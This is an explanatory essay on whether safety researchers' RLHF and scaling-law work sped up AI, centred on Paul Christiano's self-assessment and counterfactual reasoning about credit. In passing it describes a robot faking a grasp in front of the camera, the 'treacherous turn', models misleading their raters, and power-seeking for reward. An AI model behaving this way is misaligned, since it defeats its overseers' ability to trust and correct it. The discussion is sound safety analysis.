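# Did AI safety researchers speed up AI? Their own accounts and the judgments of others

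## Which research is in question, and who did it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Much of the method behind them comes from a few papers that researchers at OpenAI, a San Francisco AI laboratory, published between 2017 and 2022, one of them jointly with the London laboratory DeepMind. Several of these researchers worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some worried in particular about powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above expert level.

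Their papers made AI systems easier for developers to control and also more capable. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and investors rushed to put money into AI, critics inside the safety field asked whether people who feared powerful AI had helped speed up its development. The authors have since had to say whether the work was a mistake.

The dispute concerns two lines of research. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The other is the scaling-up of language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3, and the "scaling laws" that researchers used to predict how much better a bigger model would perform.

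### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting itself to get more of a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the problem with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision.

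In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people supply a program's goal. Others had tried this on simpler problems, and the team described its contribution as scaling human feedback up to modern neural networks. The program plays a video game or moves a simulated robot. Every so often, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program trains on the reward model's scores.

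A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. If the reward model gives clip A the score r(A) and clip B the score r(B), then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance for each clip, while a lead of 1 gives clip A about 73 percent and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since only the gap between two players matters. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than give absolute scores because their comparisons were more consistent.

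The main result was that the method needed little human effort. People judged less than 1 percent of the program's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the method did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward. It did less well on Atari games. With 5,500 comparisons, it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip. In a failure described in the same post, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its hand between the camera and the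 object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

Christiano had wanted to use language models from early on. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls a mid-2017 prototype, built with Alec Radford on an older kind of network, that did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first language version in 2019, building much of the infrastructure for large models in parallel with GPT-2. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes this version, which used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. People now compared passages of text. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the tuned model wrote story continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time. For summaries, the team used 60,000 comparisons,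 and the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because some raters judged accuracy quickly by checking for copied text.

The full recipe for an assistant came in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, presented InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, which could continue any text but often ignored what its user wanted, and went through three steps:

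1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to prompts, and the model trained to reproduce them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. This step involves no reward signal.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and the reward model trained on the pairs with the logistic formula above.
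3. Reinforcement learning. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO shifted the language model toward higher scores.

The last step has to limit how far the model changes, because a reward model is reliable only for text resembling what people have already judged. Ziegler's team and Ouyang's therefore both subtracted a penalty from the reward, β × log(p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the tuned model and its starting point give to the same answer. The penalty grows as the tuned model drifts further from its starting point.

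Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the gain, but Ouyang and colleagues found that raters still chose InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The RLHF step lowered scores on some standard language tests, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

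### Scaling laws, GPT-2 and GPT-3

The second body of work enlarged the underlying models that RLHF adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and a training set of 8 million web pages. OpenAI described it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, yet the model could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though far less well than specialised systems.

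How much more would a still larger model gain? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured their loss. Loss is a model's prediction error: the lower the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the higher the loss. It fell along a smooth power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power. For computing power, spent in the best way, the fitted law was

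L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the computing power used in training and C₀ a constant. Ten times more computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so prediction error falls by about 11 percent. That can look like a poor bargain. Halving the loss at this exponent would take 2^20, roughly a million, times more computing power. But a model with a loss of 3 gives the right next word a typical probability of about 5 percent, and an 11 percent cut raises that to nearly 7 percent, on every word of every text.

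Because the curve was predictable, a laboratory could train small models, extend the curve and estimate what a large model would achieve before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should build a model about five times larger and train it on only about twice the data. They expected the law to break down at or before about a trillion parameters, though they thought that figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. They left open whether lower loss would translate into better performance on useful tasks.

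They had no theory that explained the exponents' values. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have since offered the first theory that predicts exponents for real text when data is the limiting factor. They write that the measured laws had meanwhile "substantially guided empirical progress" in large-scale machine learning.

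*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), compared with tens for GPT-2. At Kaplan's exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about a fifth, but the change in what the model could do was easier to see. Given a few examples in its prompt and no further training, GPT-3 answered 71 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, a higher score than that of models other teams had trained for that test under the same conditions. It could also do three-digit arithmetic.

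### Chronology

- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind publish the first RLHF paper.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 but withholds the full model, citing fears of misuse.
- September 2019: OpenAI applies RLHF to GPT-2.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the work itself to 2019.
- May 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3 and soon afterwards sells access to it, its first commercial product.
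- December 2020: OpenAI (2020) announces that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, is leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project.
- Early 2021: the group founds Anthropic. Christiano also leaves OpenAI, to return to theoretical work.
- May 2021: Anthropic (2021) announces $124 million in funding, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts at least nine other former OpenAI employees there.
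- March 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a conversational model that it had also trained with RLHF.

### The people and their stated motives

The roles below come from the papers' author lists, the contribution statements by Kaplan and colleagues and Brown and colleagues, and Christiano's account of the history. The last column lists safety concerns each person had put their name to by the end of 2020 in the papers and announcements discussed here.

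| Person | RLHF | Language models and scaling | Concern in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | First author in 2017; later ran the language-model team | Early discussions of scaling | Accidents (2016), misaligned goals (2017), safe reinforcement learning (2019) |
| Dario Amodei | Christiano's manager; co-author in 2017 and 2019 | Guided the scaling-laws work; designed and led GPT-3 | Accidents (2016), misaligned goals (2017), safe reinforcement learning (2019), misuse (2019, 2020) |
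| Jan Leike | Co-author in 2017, at DeepMind; took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021 | None listed | Misaligned goals (2017) |
| Tom Brown | Co-author in 2017 and 2019 | Helped build the scaling-laws code; first author on GPT-3 | Misaligned goals (2017), safe reinforcement learning (2019), misuse (2020) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Started the language-model team in 2018 | Early discussions of scaling | Safe reinforcement learning (2019) |
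| Alec Radford | Helped with the 2017 prototype; co-author in 2019 | GPT-2, scaling laws, GPT-3 | Safe reinforcement learning (2019), misuse (2019, 2020) |
| Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | None listed | Led the scaling-laws work; predicted that a giant model would keep improving; co-authors on GPT-3 | Misuse (2020) |
| Jack Clark | None listed | Led the analysis of GPT-3's social effects | Misuse (2019, 2020) |
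| Ilya Sutskever | None listed | Early advocate of scaling; adviser on GPT-3 | Misuse (2019, 2020) |
| Ryan Lowe | Led the work of putting RLHF into products | Commented on drafts of the GPT-3 paper | None |

Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Clark all went on to Anthropic.

The RLHF researchers were the most explicit about safety. Christiano and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of machines whose objectives differ from human values, and they call communicating our real objectives "a significant step towards addressing these concerns." In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could produce dangerous behaviour. OpenAI presented the RLHF work as typical of its safety team, which Amodei led. But Christiano and colleagues open their paper with a different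 reason, that doing without hand-written rewards would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL." They knew from the start that the method would be useful, and Amodei saw no conflict between usefulness and safety. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) records his view that the research most valuable for safety also has substantial value for present-day problems.

The early statements were also mild. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues expressed concern about safety but not fear of catastrophe. They wrote that AI would probably be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity," described the risk as one of accidents, and thought that talk of superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation.

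This kind of safety concern is harder to find in the scaling work. OpenAI worried that people might use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam, rather than that the model might act against its makers' wishes. Kaplan and colleagues give scientific reasons for their work, including the hope of a theory that would explain the scaling laws as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases. Brown and colleagues, including Kaplan and McCandlish, discuss misuse again in the GPT-3 paper, along with bias and energy use. The evidence that Kaplan and McCandlish had a wider safety motive comes from a colleague's later account. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei describes all seven founders as people who "think and care a lot about AI safety" and who had known the arguments for years. The two groups were certainly in contact. Kaplan's team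 thanked Christiano and Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2016 safety paper, for discussions and comments on drafts, and the GPT-3 team thanked Christiano and Irving for early conversations about scaling.

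## What does it mean to say that research sped AI up?

When critics charge that safety researchers sped AI up, and when the researchers answer them, they may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The work contributed to AI: people used it in building later systems.
2. A product came out earlier than it would have without the work.
3. Powerful AI will arrive earlier.
4. The world is worse off.

People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the next, but each can be true while the next is false. The first can be checked in papers and code, which show who used what. The other three depend on what would have happened if the researchers had not done the work.

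### From a contribution to a worse world

If a company uses a team's new method for training chatbots in a chatbot it launches in March, the team has contributed to that chatbot. But if the company had another adequate method ready, it would have launched in March without the team's work.

Now suppose there was no second method, and that without the team's work the company would have launched in September, six months later than it did. Powerful AI may also need other things, such as a kind of chip that no factory will make for another eight years. If somebody else would have worked out the training method long before then, the early launch brings powerful AI sooner only if it also speeds up the slower parts, for instance by leading investors to build the chip factory earlier. A launch date can also move without any change in the research, when a company that already has a working model decides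 to release it sooner.

Whether an earlier arrival makes the world worse is a further question. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve. The curve's height is how good things are at a given moment, and its length is how long humanity lasts. Moving all progress forward by a short time δt shifts the curve to the left. If an outside event such as the death of the sun fixes the end date, the total value changes by about

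(v_end − v_now) × δt

where v_now and v_end are the value of a year today and of a year at the end. Humanity skips a stretch at today's level and gains one at the final level. But progress itself may bring on the end, say through a fatal technology. In that case the end moves forward as well, and the change is about −v_now × δt. If a year is worth 10 units today and 50 at the end, a one-year head start gains 40 units in the first case and loses 10 in the second. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving: the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Ord does not try to settle which case is ours.

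Both formulas assume that everything moves forward together, including institutions and moral understanding, so they don't cover research that speeds up AI alone. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord warned that if capabilities research accelerates more than safety research and governance, people will reach any given level of AI less prepared. On this view, the harm comes from the gap between capabilities and preparation, and a researcher who sped up both equally would not have widened it.

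Even people who expect AI to be dangerous disagree about whether sooner is worse. Bostrom, in the 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery, but the risk of dying also accumulates while they wait. He concludes that people now alive have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, though he notes that he leaves out other important factors, including how timing affects existential risk from an impersonal point of view. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is among the people whose life expectancy Bostrom considers, and he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Two people could therefore agree that a piece of research brought powerful AI forward by a month and still disagree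 about whether it did any harm.

### How much earlier? A simple model

The third claim is the one people try to quantify. To understand what their numbers mean, we can measure progress in units of one ordinary day's work by the whole field. If powerful AI is D units away and nothing changes, it will arrive in D days.

Now let some piece of research raise the rate of progress by a fraction s for a period of T days. During that period the field covers (1 + s)T units where it would have covered T. The remaining distance is D − (1 + s)T, at the ordinary rate of one unit a day, so the whole journey takes

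T + D − (1 + s)T = D − sT

days. The finish comes s times T days sooner. If progress runs 10 percent faster for six months, or about 182 days, the head start is 0.10 × 182, about 18 days. D has dropped out of the answer: as long as the finish lies beyond the six months, it comes 18 days sooner whether powerful AI was five years away or fifty. The burst is temporary but the head start lasts.

The two sides of the dispute can also misunderstand each other because the same speedup sounds large when described as "ten percent faster for half a year" and very small when described as "18 days."

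The model leaves out replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work soon anyway. Suppose a new method makes all AI research 10 percent faster, and a second team would have found it six months after the first. The first team deserves credit or blame only for the speedup during those six months. T is therefore the second team's delay, and the head start is again 18 days. If the second team had been two months behind, the head start would have been 6 days.

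At the other extreme, nobody else would ever have found the method. If powerful AI was ten years away at the old rate, it now arrives in 10 / 1.1 years, or about eleven months sooner. Ord calls a lasting change in the rate a "speed-up" and a shift by a fixed amount of time an "advancement." He suspects that most apparent speed-ups are really advancements, because someone else would eventually have made the same discovery. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. But he allows for exceptions, such as the phonetic alphabet, which was invented only once. Determining which kind of discovery scaled-up language models were requires evidence from outside the model about what other laboratories were doing.

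Some people excuse or dismiss research entirely because others would have done it anyway. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it must have been neutral. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that getting things done sooner is the main effect of work in most of science and engineering. Bostrom made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to its fifteenth chapter, he says that a discovery makes information arrive earlier, which matters little for many questions in mathematics but a great deal for AI safety.

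This reasoning applies to benefits as well as harms. If a second team was six months behind, the first team brought forward both the method's dangers and its help to safety research by six months. A researcher cannot fairly use replaceability to shrink the harm while counting the benefit in full. Still, six extra months with a safety technique could be worth far more or far less than 18 days of lost time.

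Some of the time gained can also be lost later. An exciting result might lead investors to spend money this year that they would otherwise have spent next year. If progress is 10 percent faster for six months and 5 percent slower for the next six, both compared with what would have happened otherwise, the field gains 18 days and then loses 9. Christiano thinks effects like this cancel most of what people would gain by holding research back. His argument depends on whether early progress makes later progress less abrupt.

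The effect of a head start also depends on the pace of later progress. Suppose that in 2035 a new generation of chips goes on sale and AI research starts to run three times as fast. The field then makes 18 days' worth of the old progress in 6 days, so the same head start brings powerful AI forward by only 6 days.

This last calculation holds only if the faster period begins on a fixed date, but AI itself might make research faster. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a path on which early AI tools speed up research a little and later ones do most of the research. On that path, a field with an 18-day head start also gets its faster tools 18 days sooner, so it reaches every later stage 18 days early. To estimate how much an early gain changes the arrival date, one therefore needs a view on why later progress will be fast, as well as how fast it will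 be.

### Why contributions can add up to more than 100 percent

Suppose two people found a company worth $100 million, and neither could have started it without the other. Then each founder made a difference of $100 million, and the two differences add up to $200 million, twice what the company is worth.

Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to add them. The first is the difference between the real world and one in which only the first founder is missing, and the second is the same comparison for the second founder. Their achievement as a pair is the difference between the real world and one without either founder, which is $100 million.

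A commenter brought up two such founders in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano was arguing there with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Habryka had credited ChatGPT with a large increase in AI investment. Christiano objected that investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders and much else. He thought that if each of these got similar credit, their effects would add up to far more than the variation they were meant to explain.

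Later in the exchange he conceded, in Habryka's favour, that variances have to add up to 100 percent but effect sizes do not. In his example, the level of investment typically varies by $100 billion, and a hundred causes each move it up or down by $10 billion. If the causes are independent, some of their effects cancel out, and the typical total swing is √(100 × 10²) = 100, in billions of dollars. The individual effects, added up regardless of direction, come to $1,000 billion. ChatGPT could therefore have had a large effect even if many other things did too, though this does not show that it did.

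Counterfactual contributions can also add up to too little. *Shapley values*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2019), gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had not existed, the other would still have invented it, so on this measure neither contributed anything. Sempere then imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2 and release it, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so their contributions add up to zero even though the first release did damage.

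Sempere would rather divide credit and blame by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining, and the shares always add up to the total. The $100 million company is worth nothing until both founders have joined, so each founder adds $100 million in half of the orders and nothing in the other half, and gets a share of $50 million. Each of the ten people who copied GPT-2 gets a tenth of the damage.

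The rule gives some credit even to a person who takes a job that somebody else would have taken. Suppose a laboratory has one opening and two equally good applicants, and the project needs the laboratory and either one of them. Each applicant's counterfactual contribution is zero if the other would have taken the job. But each has a Shapley share of one sixth, because in one of the six orders in which the three could join, that applicant is the one who completes the pair. The laboratory gets the other two thirds. Oddly, the applicant who isn't hired gets as large a share as the one who is, because the shares depend on what each could have added and not on who got the job.

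The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. If a project needs both a laboratory and an investor, each gets half. If the laboratory is counted instead as four indispensable researchers, each of the five parties gets a fifth, and the investor's share falls from 50 percent to 20 percent even though the project is the same.

No formula can therefore give the percentage of the blame for faster AI that belongs to a particular researcher. A dozen people may each have been necessary to an advance, and showing that one of them was necessary doesn't reduce the responsibility of the other eleven. Even if somebody else would have done the work of any one member of a group, that cannot excuse the group as a whole. When the members share a motive and talk to one another, as the safety researchers at OpenAI did, it also makes sense to ask what would have happened if all of them had held back.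 The effect could be much larger than that of any one person leaving.

Someone deciding whether to take a job still needs the individual counterfactual, because she controls only her own choice. Blame for past work usually depends on what people knew and intended at the time, which neither method of counting includes.

### Effects that a count of months leaves out

Research can also change the conditions under which powerful AI arrives without changing the date. For example, it might arrive on the same day whether two companies or six are at the frontier. But a joint slowdown would be harder to arrange with six, because it would have to hold among fifteen pairs of rivals instead of one, and any one company could spoil it.

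Christiano suggested to Habryka that more people entering the field might matter more than the change in timelines. Habryka agreed that this was one of his main worries. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AI labs, and he expected regulation to become much harder once both had committed to AI. Another commenter thought regulation could become easier instead, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow but their smaller competitors cannot.

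The distance between competitors matters too. Ord points out in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that when progress is steady, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the leader may end up the equivalent of many years ahead. Research that gave one company a lead of a few weeks could then have a much larger effect on who controls powerful AI than on when it arrives.

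Some of these effects also change the date, since new competitors bring money and staff. If an estimate in months already includes that extra investment, adding the new competitors' spending would count it twice. Their effect on cooperation and caution should still be counted separately.

A startling product attracts investors, but it also alerts voters and politicians. One participant in the LessWrong discussion expected a run of such products to make people more willing to support regulation. If a launch brought powerful AI forward by a month and an effective safety law forward by a year, counting only the month would miss much of the launch's effect.

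The effect of publication habits is even harder to express as time. When a respected team publishes a full recipe, its rivals learn the method and younger researchers learn that publishing recipes is normal, which makes it easier for the next team to do the same. A team that withholds something others are about to publish may delay nobody, but it may still make restraint more respectable. Ord argues that people who think about AI underrate changes of this kind. He says that researchers refrain from cloning humans mostly because they do not want to do it, and that a norm becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. In Sempere's example, a shared norm against releasing the model could have prevented the damage, although none of the ten people could have prevented it by holding back alone.

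## What does Paul Christiano say about RLHF?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, has published the most detailed self-assessment of anyone whose work is in dispute. He wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it he says he still stands behind his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and responds to arguments that the work did more harm than good.

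In December 2021, Christiano told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 percent worse in expectation. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. The figure is an average over good and bad outcomes, and he thought humanity would lose close to everything if alignment failed completely.

### From a 2015 idea to a product team

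Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take actions that rate highly. He contrasts this with attempts to write down human values as a formula. He expected simple versions to have two problems: people often can't tell whether an action will have good consequences, and an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, then turn on its overseers too fast for them to respond (what safety researchers call a treacherous turn). He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

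He already had remedies in mind, such as iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it, and a new AI then learns from the answers. But every remedy required an AI to learn from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to and many safety researchers thought that was impractical for more mundane reasons. They had little interest in how the approach might fail later because they didn't expect it to work at all. Christiano says he worked on RLHF to make work on the remedies possible and to give people a reason to do it.

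When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered an experiment with synthetic feedback, in which a program would supply the ratings and the researchers would show only that the method worked with a practical number of them. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that it would be more compelling to use real people from the start.

At the time, Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year. He now says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, also saw RLHF as a beginning and wanted to go on to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Irving was more confident than Christiano that language models were the right place to study these methods, and he built the larger team that did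 so.

When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. The team refined the method until it looked ready for production, and some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. That work later became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. Others worked on simple tasks that people could judge only with an AI's help, a step toward amplification.

Christiano returned to theory at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the team. In *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session that spring, Christiano said he would probably have moved sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to align leading models, and he described strong teams doing that work as "an unusually unambiguous good thing."

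Most of this is Christiano's own recollection, but his claim that RLHF was always meant as a first step has older support. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, published in July 2023, he points to a scheme he described in 2016, in which models trained with RLHF would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting tasks into parts. He had therefore described the larger plan before ChatGPT made his earlier work controversial.

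### The case for doing it

Christiano thinks it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone has put the basic solutions into practice. A researcher who says that RLHF would fail in some subtle way will convince few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure, and even fewer if current models misbehave in many cruder ways.

Once researchers have a basic method that works, they can also see which problems to drop. Christiano says much earlier alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, and that much of it was needed only if RLHF took too much human labour. When a reader asked for an example, he named inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from indirect evidence such as their behaviour. He said that in many cases its main advantage is that it needs less data, but its conclusions about people's preferences are predictably worse.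 The 2017 finding that RLHF needs little human effort was therefore useful to safety researchers whether or not they used the method.

He also argues that more ambitious methods, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, build directly on RLHF. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge another AI's work. Both methods still require a model to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Christiano considers both plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people.

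Finally, Christiano argues that building things provides evidence and skill that theory does not. He is partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who he says often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that people can build complicated things in small steps. He thinks that if safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, they could end up doing no engineering at all, and would then be implementing their ideas for the first time when mistakes were most dangerous.

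The argument from engineering skill holds even if RLHF itself turns out to be a dead end. Much of the rest of the case depends on whether researchers moved on to the harder problems and whether they could do so early enough for the head start to matter.

### The objections he considers

The most common complaint is that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so speeds up dangerous capabilities. Christiano wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now," because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental contributions to be small too. He also thinks it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones, which might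 keep taxes down but is a poor way to reduce the harm they do. He also expects that progress would speed up after any delay, cancelling much of it.

He put numbers on the second of these answers a few weeks later, when staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, criticised his post in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). In the comments he offered a rough formula for safety research in general:

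cost / benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which he put at 1 to 10 percent. B is how much a safety researcher accidentally speeds up capabilities, as a fraction of how much the same person would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, and he used 10. If A is 1 percent, the accidental harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, or 1 percent of the benefit. If A is 10 percent, the harm is 10 percent of the benefit. After further adjustments, he settled on about 1 percent.

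The formula's result depends almost entirely on B. Christiano thought that many people in the safety community would put B at 100 percent, and at ten times that for the alignment work they considered good. At B = 10, the harm is between one and ten times the benefit, and he agreed that it would then be a major consideration in choosing projects. His own guess of 10 percent is an average over all safety projects, and RLHF is not typical, because few others have gone into a product with a hundred million users. He had written in the January post that the details of a particular case could overturn the general expectation. The formula is a good reason not to worry about most safety research, but it is little help in judging his own.

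Some critics fear that RLHF hides problems, because a model learns to avoid whatever looks bad to its raters while harmful behaviour that looks fine survives. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results, which produces realistic examples of an AI misleading the people who judge it. He also doesn't believe that developers without RLHF would look for deeper solutions. He thinks they would try "a thousand other hacks" first, and could add RLHF later anyway.

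Others think that RLHF produces more dangerous systems than imitation does. They argue that a model trained only to predict text inherits some safety from the ordinary human writing it learned from. One commenter argued that training such a model to be polite, for example, changes its other behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. Christiano replied that almost all the changes the commenter described already appear after supervised fine-tuning. He thought RLHF was probably not more dangerous than imitation when the resulting systems are equally useful, but he called the question complicated and said he was uncertain.

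Christiano did accept one simple argument for imitation. An imitator won't deliberately do what the person it copies would not do, while a system trained on reward may find harmful and very creative ways to get it. He says he worries most about a similar danger, that an AI will take power away from people because doing so earns a high reward. But he argues that people are much more likely to avoid such risks by understanding them than by hoping nobody ever thinks of RLHF.

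The last objection is that training an AI on human judgments will never align a very powerful one, so RLHF is a first step in the wrong direction and its success hides how badly the field is doing. Christiano says this would be "a pretty powerful argument" if it were true, because most of the benefits he claims would not be real. But he does not find the case for it convincing. He writes that almost all the arguments concern systems beyond human level, and that it is unclear how far beyond. He also considers it an open empirical question whether an AI would learn to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims. He thinks the existing arguments make that plausible but cannot raise its probability from 50 to 90 percent. He adds that critics have not shown that RLHF can't be fundamentally improved.

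This disagreement matters more than the others because someone who thinks the approach might work can accept a fairly large acceleration, while someone who thinks it can't work sees no benefit that would justify even a small one. Christiano does not count all RLHF work as safety work. He wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically good, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

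### His ranking of himself, and what he concedes

Christiano had considered the possibility of harm before ChatGPT. In the 2021 question session, someone asked him what had happened if, a hundred years later, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world. He gave five possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work on alignment. The last was that what he called alignment had significantly hastened the arrival of catastrophically dangerous AI, either because developers needed these techniques to build anything with a big impact or because they made AI more attractive to build. He added that he would be only a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time.

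In a later footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him in the "top 100 people accelerating AI progress but not in the top 10" and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He calls these wild guesses and says there is room for debate in either direction. He says he added the footnote long after writing the post because readers had interpreted the post in very different ways, and he mentions Oliver Habryka's comments and a response by Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer.

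In the footnote to the sentence about RLHF not being important to the bottom line, Christiano now says that in some sense he caused a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to write it off as "not that important." He still thinks that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used. He could rank high on the list and still have moved the date by only a few days, because thousands of people work on AI. But the ranking covers his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF, and he does not say how much each contributed to it.

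In the comments he made two larger concessions. He found the argument about timing the most compelling one against the value of his work. Most of the follow-up to RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only afterwards. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that split a task into parts, to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude," a factor of about a hundred. He admitted that safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited smaller models.

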